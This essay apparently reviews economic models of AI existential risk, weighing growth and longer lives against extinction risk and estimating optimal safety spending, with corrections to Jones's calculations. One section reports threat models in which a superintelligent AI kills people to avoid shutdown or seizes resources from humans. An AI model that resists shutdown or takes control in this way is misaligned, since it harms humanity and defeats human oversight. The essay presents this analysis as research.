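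The claim about poor countries is plausible, but the functions with γ = 2 or 3 are unreliable for judging it, because Jones sets ū for the average American. With γ = 2, flow utility reaches zero at about 14% of US consumption, as in the comparison with 1900. Jones doesn't calculate the threshold for γ = 3, but his formula, 6.5 − 1/(2c²), is negative below about 28%. In Jones and Klenow's data from the 2000s, average consumption was about 7% of the US level in China and 16% in South Africa. Below the threshold, extinction counts as an improvement, so running AI would be worthwhile in the model at any level of risk.

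In the 2013 draft of *Life and growth*, Jones noted that such a level of consumption exists but called it very low and said he could ignore it. Ignoring it is reasonable in a model of Americans getting richer, but not in a claim about the poorest countries.

The distortion starts well above the zero point. Setting γ = 2 makes Americans cautious, but at a quarter of US consumption it makes a year of life worth only 0.75 years of consumption. At that level, 10% growth would justify an extinction risk of up to 13% a year. Under log utility, the limit would be 2.2%.

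The AI models could borrow Jones and Klenow's remedy, the extra fifth of average US consumption inside the utility function. Keeping v at 6 for the average American then requires ū = 5, and the value of a year of life becomes

v(c) = 5c + 1

This never falls below 1, so a year of life is always worth at least the consumption in it. At a quarter of US consumption, the highest acceptable risk is 4.4% a year, still well above the American limit of 1.7%. The American results hardly change, with AI running for 5.9 years instead of 4.5 and a total risk of 6% instead of 4%. Jones's claim about poor countries therefore still holds with the repaired function, but the size of the difference depends on how much consumption one adds.

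### Growth without AI, and the option to wait

In the first model, consumption stops growing as soon as AI use stops, which overstates the benefit of AI. Houlden lets consumption grow at 2% a year without AI and spreads the extinction risk over time. With 10% growth from AI, 1% annual risk and almost logarithmic utility, the optimal time to use AI falls from 37 years to 15, and the total extinction risk falls from about 31% to 14%. Houlden finds smaller effects when AI brings 30% growth.

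With γ = 2, the change can mean that using AI is never worth the risk. In the example above, the future without AI was worth 325 units, 25 short of the ceiling. A year of AI at 1% risk lowers expected value by 3.25 units. Eight extra percentage points of growth reduce the shortfall by about 8%, or 2 units, so neither the first year nor any later one is worth the risk.

Jones acknowledges that it may be better to delay AI while its risks can still fall. Houlden tests a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming 30% growth from AI. The pause raises welfare only when the curvature of utility is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.3% of the discounted value of the future.

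Houlden also looked for the best length of pause, assuming that each year of waiting cuts the annual risk by 10% or 20%. When utility was sharply curved, the original results favoured no pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had settled on local optima, and that correcting this made a pause worthwhile in more cases. The original table is therefore poor evidence against waiting. But Houlden also points out that the assumed cuts in risk favour a pause, because waiting is unlikely to make AI safer unless people also invest in safety research.

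### More people, or no people

Jones's planner is a total utilitarian, who adds up the utility of everyone who ever lives. Extra consumption has diminishing returns, but extra people do not. Houlden shows what follows if AI also makes the population grow at rate n. The stopping rule in the first model becomes

v(c*) = g/(δ − n)

Population growth of 1% cancels half of a 2% extinction risk. If n is larger than δ, AI should never stop.

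harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a pseudonymous blog post, finds the same problem in the second model. When AI raises population growth from 1% to 2%, the cutoff goes from 30% to 52%, and faster population growth can push it all the way to certain extinction. A society that made such choices repeatedly would be sure to destroy itself. Giving population diminishing returns as well brings the cutoff down to 36% with a logarithm and 8% with a more sharply curved function. But the 36% depends on counting today's population as 1, and another unit would give another answer, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size. By harsimony's count, the median published estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was 25%, below three of these four cutoffs.

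One commenter in *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that Jones makes risky options look too good by leaving out digital people and the vast future that extinction would destroy. The point about the future is partly right, because low discounting pushes the acceptable risk towards zero when AI brings only growth. But if AI created billions of digital people with good lives, a total utilitarian would accept more risk to bring them about.

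Another complaint is that so many of the inputs are unknown or matters of opinion that the mathematics adds nothing. Jones concedes much of this, and told SIEPR that his results are neither predictive nor prescriptive. Cutoffs that range from 1.9% to 95% can't settle whether to build AI, but they do show which opinions matter. For example, few people would have guessed that someone with γ = 2 should take a much larger risk for a longer life than for infinite wealth.

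Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same risk either way. He grants that many people regard extinction as worse, which could lower the cutoffs. The equivalence also depends on the second model's assumption that births are proportional to population, so losing a tenth of the people alive today makes every later generation a tenth smaller. Real populations can recover from such a loss, but not from extinction. If extinction were twice as bad as the model assumes, every cutoff would halve, and the 29% for growth with longer lives would become 14.5%.

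## 2025–2026: how much to spend on reducing the risk

In the models of 2023 and 2024, society chooses whether to use AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes AI will arrive anyway and asks what share of income society should spend to make it less likely to kill everyone.

### A short argument and a pandemic

Jones uses a round figure of about $10 million for the value US agencies place on a statistical life. Removing a 1% risk of death is then worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, spreading the $100,000 over that period comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

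That amount is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk, so it measures the value of safety but not how much safety money can buy. Jones marks the argument "incomplete so far" in his slides of August 2025 for this reason. The argument also multiplies a VSL by a risk of 1 in 100, which is too large for that multiplication to be accurate.

Jones's other benchmark is the pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP while responding to a disease that killed about 0.3% of people, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. Jones grants that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% to be the right amount. Another difficulty is that the 0.3% died despite the precautions. The lost output should be weighed against the deaths that were prevented, and that number is much less certain.

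### The model

A representative person has income y and spends x of it on safety for one period of T years. Extinction, if it comes, comes at the end of the period. The person chooses x to maximise

u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] · β · V

where V is the utility of the rest of life and β discounts it. The best x makes the last dollar equally valuable in both uses:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

With income set to 1, so that x is also the share of income spent, this becomes

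x/(1 − x) = η · δ(x) · βV/[u′(c)·c]

Here η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second factor is the risk, and the third is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Jones first uses numbers he considers low, which give 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8% of GDP. The 180 is $10 million divided by consumption of $56,000 per person. Dividing it by 40 remaining years gives a v of about 4.5, less than the 6 in his other papers.

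For a fuller answer he needs to say how risk responds to money. He assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−ax), with a = −T · log(1 − ξ)

Without spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a fraction ξ of that removable part. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is 10 years. Spending a year's GDP would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

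Curvature is 2, and the baseline gives no weight to future generations. A 40-year-old has only 30 years left when the danger arrives, so Jones scales the 180 down to 135, and discounting at about 1% a year brings it to 122. The first-order condition is then

e^(6.93x) = 6.93 × 0.005 × 122 × (1 − x)² = 4.23 × (1 − x)²

Both sides equal about 3 when x is 0.158, so Jones's answer is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This lowers the risk to 0.67%.

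| Change from the baseline | Spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only a fifth of the risk removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of it | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| Danger 20 years away | 10.2 | 0.62 |
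| Some concern for future people | 29.5 | 0.56 |

The last row also includes one future generation as large as today's population. Jones values a newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old, so adding this generation triples V.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the initial risk from 0 to 2%, the removable fraction from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million and the horizon from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. Optimal spending was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Letting the initial risk go as high as 10% raised the average to 20.7%.

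Zero is the right answer when even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Setting x = 0 in the first-order condition gives

a · φ · δ₀ · β · V/u′(y) < 1

Jones approximates the left side as ξ · T · WTP, where WTP is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk. In the baseline, WTP is about 0.6 of a year's GDP, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. Dividing either φ or ξ by five lowers the left side to 0.6, and the best policy is then to spend nothing.

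The abstract of Jones's chapter in the 2025 NBER volume *The Economics of Transformative AI* repeats the working paper's headline figures of 5% of GDP a year from the short argument and at least 1% in most cases from the model. It changes the period of danger from "the next decade" to the next decade or two. The August slides report the same simulations as the March draft.

### Years and decades

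The baseline answer fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income. Yet by Jones's figure, removing all of the removable risk is worth only 0.6 of a year's income, and this programme removes two-thirds of that risk. In dollars, a person with an income of $56,000 a year would give up about $88,000 in total to cut the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life.

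The units don't match. In the risk formula, x = 1 means a decade of income, since Jones treats one year's GDP as x = 1/10. But the 122 in the first-order condition is in years of consumption, and would be 12.2 in decades. The mismatch overstates the value of safety relative to its cost by a factor of ten, and explains the extra T in the condition for zero spending. The short argument avoids the mistake because it divides the $100,000 by the number of years.

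When the units match, 4.23 becomes 0.423. The first dollar then buys 42 cents' worth of safety, so the model's optimal spending in the baseline is zero. By a rough calculation, optimal spending would also be zero in more than four in five of the simulated cases, instead of one in three.

Spending can still be justified after this correction. For a ten-year horizon, the correction means that each of Jones's results applies to a risk ten times as high. Spending 8.3% of GDP a year is optimal if the initial risk is 5%, and 15.8% is optimal if it is 10%. Those two risk levels are the median answers, depending on the wording of the question, in the survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites. But a 1% risk no longer necessarily justifies spending. If half the risk is removable, a 1% risk would justify spending only if a year's GDP could remove more than about 80% of the removable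 part.

The quick estimate of 1.8% needs the same correction. It should be 1.8% of one year's GDP in total, or 0.18% a year for ten years. That is still around $55 billion a year for the United States, if the assumed effectiveness of 0.01 is right.

### What the money would buy

Nobody has measured φ or ξ, so it was reasonable for Jones to set each to one half and vary them widely. But how much to spend depends on them as much as on the value of life.

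Shulman and Thornley make a similar recommendation in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, but they are far more optimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. They consider catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, from nuclear war, engineered pandemics or AI. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put an American's chance of dying in one over the next decade at about 1%. They list measures costing less than $400 billion over ten years that they judge would lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

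Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, so the measures would save 0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million, or about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting for ten years at 7%, the highest rate considered, leaves $646 billion. About four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test even if future generations are given no weight.

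That last step is the main point for Shulman and Thornley. Longtermists, who give great weight to future people, often argue for preventing extinction for the sake of the enormous future population. The same argument would justify severe sacrifices now for tiny reductions in risk, which no democratic electorate would accept. Under cost-benefit analysis, people would instead pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them.

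The calculations are also more reliable than Jones's in one respect, because each American's risk falls by about 1 in 1,800, and a VSL still works reasonably well for a change of that size.

In Jones's baseline, however, the first $400 billion would lower extinction risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction of 0.1 points, about 22 times as large, and they think the true figure is probably five times higher again. They support the 0.1 points with a thought experiment, in which they consider all the worlds consistent with present evidence and ask whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Perhaps they would, but most of the money goes to biosecurity, where they can point to the known cost of Covid-19. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion, and Shulman and Thornley don't estimate separately what that part achieves.

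Actual spending is far smaller. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the world total for AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million. If this rough figure is anywhere near right, guesses about what spending a whole year's GDP would do are of little help in deciding about the next billion dollars. The first billion might pay for the most obvious research and be worth far more than either model allows.

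A commenter on that post worried that spending $100 billion a year would leave the world worse off than spending nothing, noting that many people who work on AI risk accuse others in the field of having increased it. Jones's risk function excludes this possibility because δ(x) can only fall as spending rises. Another commenter pointed out that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the VSL. That is a fair objection from a donor deciding where to give, but it has less force against a government that already spends millions of dollars per life saved on road safety and clean air, which is the comparison Jones makes.

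Gans, an economist who attended the NBER conference where the paper was discussed, thinks there is little to spend the money on. He argues that the only known method for dealing with superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and "that ain't happening" because AI is worth too much. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, argues more cautiously that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast AI develops, so it may be impossible to choose safety spending separately from the pace of development.

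If they are right, the main drawbacks of safety are lost growth and delayed cures, and the 2025 model leaves both out. It treats income as unaffected by what society spends on safety. Gans's prediction doesn't show that a slowdown would be a mistake, because everyone could be better off if all AI developers slowed down, even though they earn a lot by continuing. He also understates the alternatives to a slowdown. Shulman and Thornley list research on making AI systems do what people intend and on understanding how neural networks work. Neither requires a general slowdown, though how much such research would reduce the risk is again a guess.

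### Who would pay

Government spending to avoid extinction from other causes is another benchmark. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, estimates that US efforts to find and deflect asteroids cost at most $3 billion and lowered the chance of a strike wiping out the US population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. With 340 million people, that is about 4,000 expected lives saved at roughly $0.75 million each, whereas Jones values a life at $7.5 million when the danger arrives.

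The low price per life may mean that NASA found a cheap way to reduce the risk, not that Americans care only a tenth as much about extinction as the VSL implies. Chevalier's inference holds only if more money would have bought more safety at the same rate, which she says may be untrue. She suggests two other explanations for the low spending. The public may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or people may find very small probabilities hard to judge. The second seems more likely to deserve attention with AI, where even the experts disagree about the probability.

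Spending on AI safety also has a free-rider problem. A country that makes AI safer protects everybody, including countries that paid nothing, whereas someone who stayed at home in 2020 mainly protected himself and his family. Asteroid defense has the same problem, and Chevalier notes that few besides the United States and Europe spend anything meaningful on it. A country under pressure to grow might even respond to American restraint by taking more risks with AI.

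Jones sees a similar problem among companies. In an interview with Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), he described a prisoner's dilemma in which each laboratory reasons that the race will go on without it and that it may be safer than its rivals. He suggested a tax on AI chips to fund safety research, and international controls like those on nuclear weapons. He still recommended spending at least 1% of GDP, more than $310 billion a year, though he said he couldn't give an exact figure. The August slides had concluded that a smaller amount, a third of 1% of GDP or $100 billion, was easy to justify.

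### Would AI have a reason to kill anyone?

Gans's second objection is to a common account of the risk itself, in which a superintelligent AI kills people because it expects them to switch it off. Gans argues that people fail to slow AI down because it is so valuable, and that they have no reason to destroy it for the same reason. An AI that understood this would have nothing to fear, so the danger would arise only once AI stopped being useful.

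The argument addresses only one motive for conflict, self-preservation. Even a valuable system trying to preserve itself would have reason to see people as a threat, because they routinely replace valuable software with better versions. Conflict can also begin without a threat. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes AI systems competing with people for energy and raw materials because most goals are easier to achieve with more resources. Gans also accepts that malicious people could use AI to cause great harm before any such conflict. Jones's δ includes that danger, so even ruling out conflict over self-preservation would lower the risk without eliminating it.

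Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, analyzes the harder case of an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants resources for itself. A ruler who expects to collect taxes for years does better by letting his subjects prosper than by robbing them of everything. By the same logic, Thompson argues, such an AI would destroy humanity only if it cared little about the future and people could neither punish it nor move to a rival AI.

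Thompson's argument depends on people producing something the AI wants. In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, so a patient AI might gain more from the land and energy people use than from their work. The argument is a good reason to assume that misaligned AI would not be certain to cause extinction, but it doesn't provide a figure for δ.

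### Growth, longer lives and the timing of AI

Growiec and Prettner take up both of Jones's questions, asking how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk. In their best scenario, an aligned AI runs a fully automated economy that grows about as fast as computing power, which has historically risen 20 to 30% a year. In other scenarios, a misaligned AI causes human extinction, either immediately or some time after taking control.

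They value life by the long-run utility that people would lose to extinction. With what they consider realistic risk aversion, the planner would spend a great deal to reduce even a small risk, and might refuse to develop the technology if some risk remained. They say that only unbounded utility can reverse this result, but that is too strong once AI also lengthens lives. In Jones's earlier model, utility was bounded and a risk of about 25% was still worth taking to halve mortality.

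The agreement with Jones adds less support than it seems to, because both results depend on a ceiling on the utility of consumption. Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world underinvests in AI safety. A high willingness to pay supports that conclusion only if there are effective ways to spend money on reducing the risk.

Bostrom (2026), a philosopher known for his early warnings about superintelligence, now finds in many of his models that even a high probability of catastrophe is worth accepting to develop it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in this case ageing and ordinary disease. He counts quality-adjusted life years, which give a year in poor health less weight than a healthy one, and only for people who already exist. He does not use a VSL or convert life years into dollars.

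The simplest version assumes that people have about 40 years left on average and that superintelligence would give them 1,400. Launching it then raises expected years of life as long as the chance that everyone dies is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This calculation trades lives against lives, as Jones does, but with a far larger medical benefit. It also treats a 97% chance of extinction as no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, which almost anyone would reject.

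Accepting a 97% risk when the only alternative is never launching does not imply launching today. Suppose 1% of people die each year and the risk from launching now is 20%. If the launch is delayed a year, 1% of people lose their 80% chance of a very long life, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The 1,400 years appear on both sides of this comparison and cancel out. In Bostrom's models, which allow for safety progress, the best policy is often to move quickly until the technology is ready and then pause briefly before full deployment. This makes sense if safety research advances fastest once there is a finished system to study, but much less sense if the risk falls mainly through slow work beforehand.

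Bostrom says that he has set aside the view that gives weight to future generations, and that a judgement about timing would need to consider it. Jones's baseline also leaves out future generations, yet he favours large spending on safety, while Bostrom is willing to accept large risks. These positions are compatible because longer lives after AI increase both the benefit of reaching it and the loss from dying on the way. In Jones's model, raising the value of life after AI from $10 million to $15 million increases optimal safety spending from 15.8% to 20.2% of GDP.

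The timing of the benefits also matters. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large economic gains will come only when machines can do nearly all of the tasks that production depends on, because the remaining tasks limit output. But an AI that excelled only at software could help someone attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, so the danger could arrive years before the growth and cures that are supposed to justify it.
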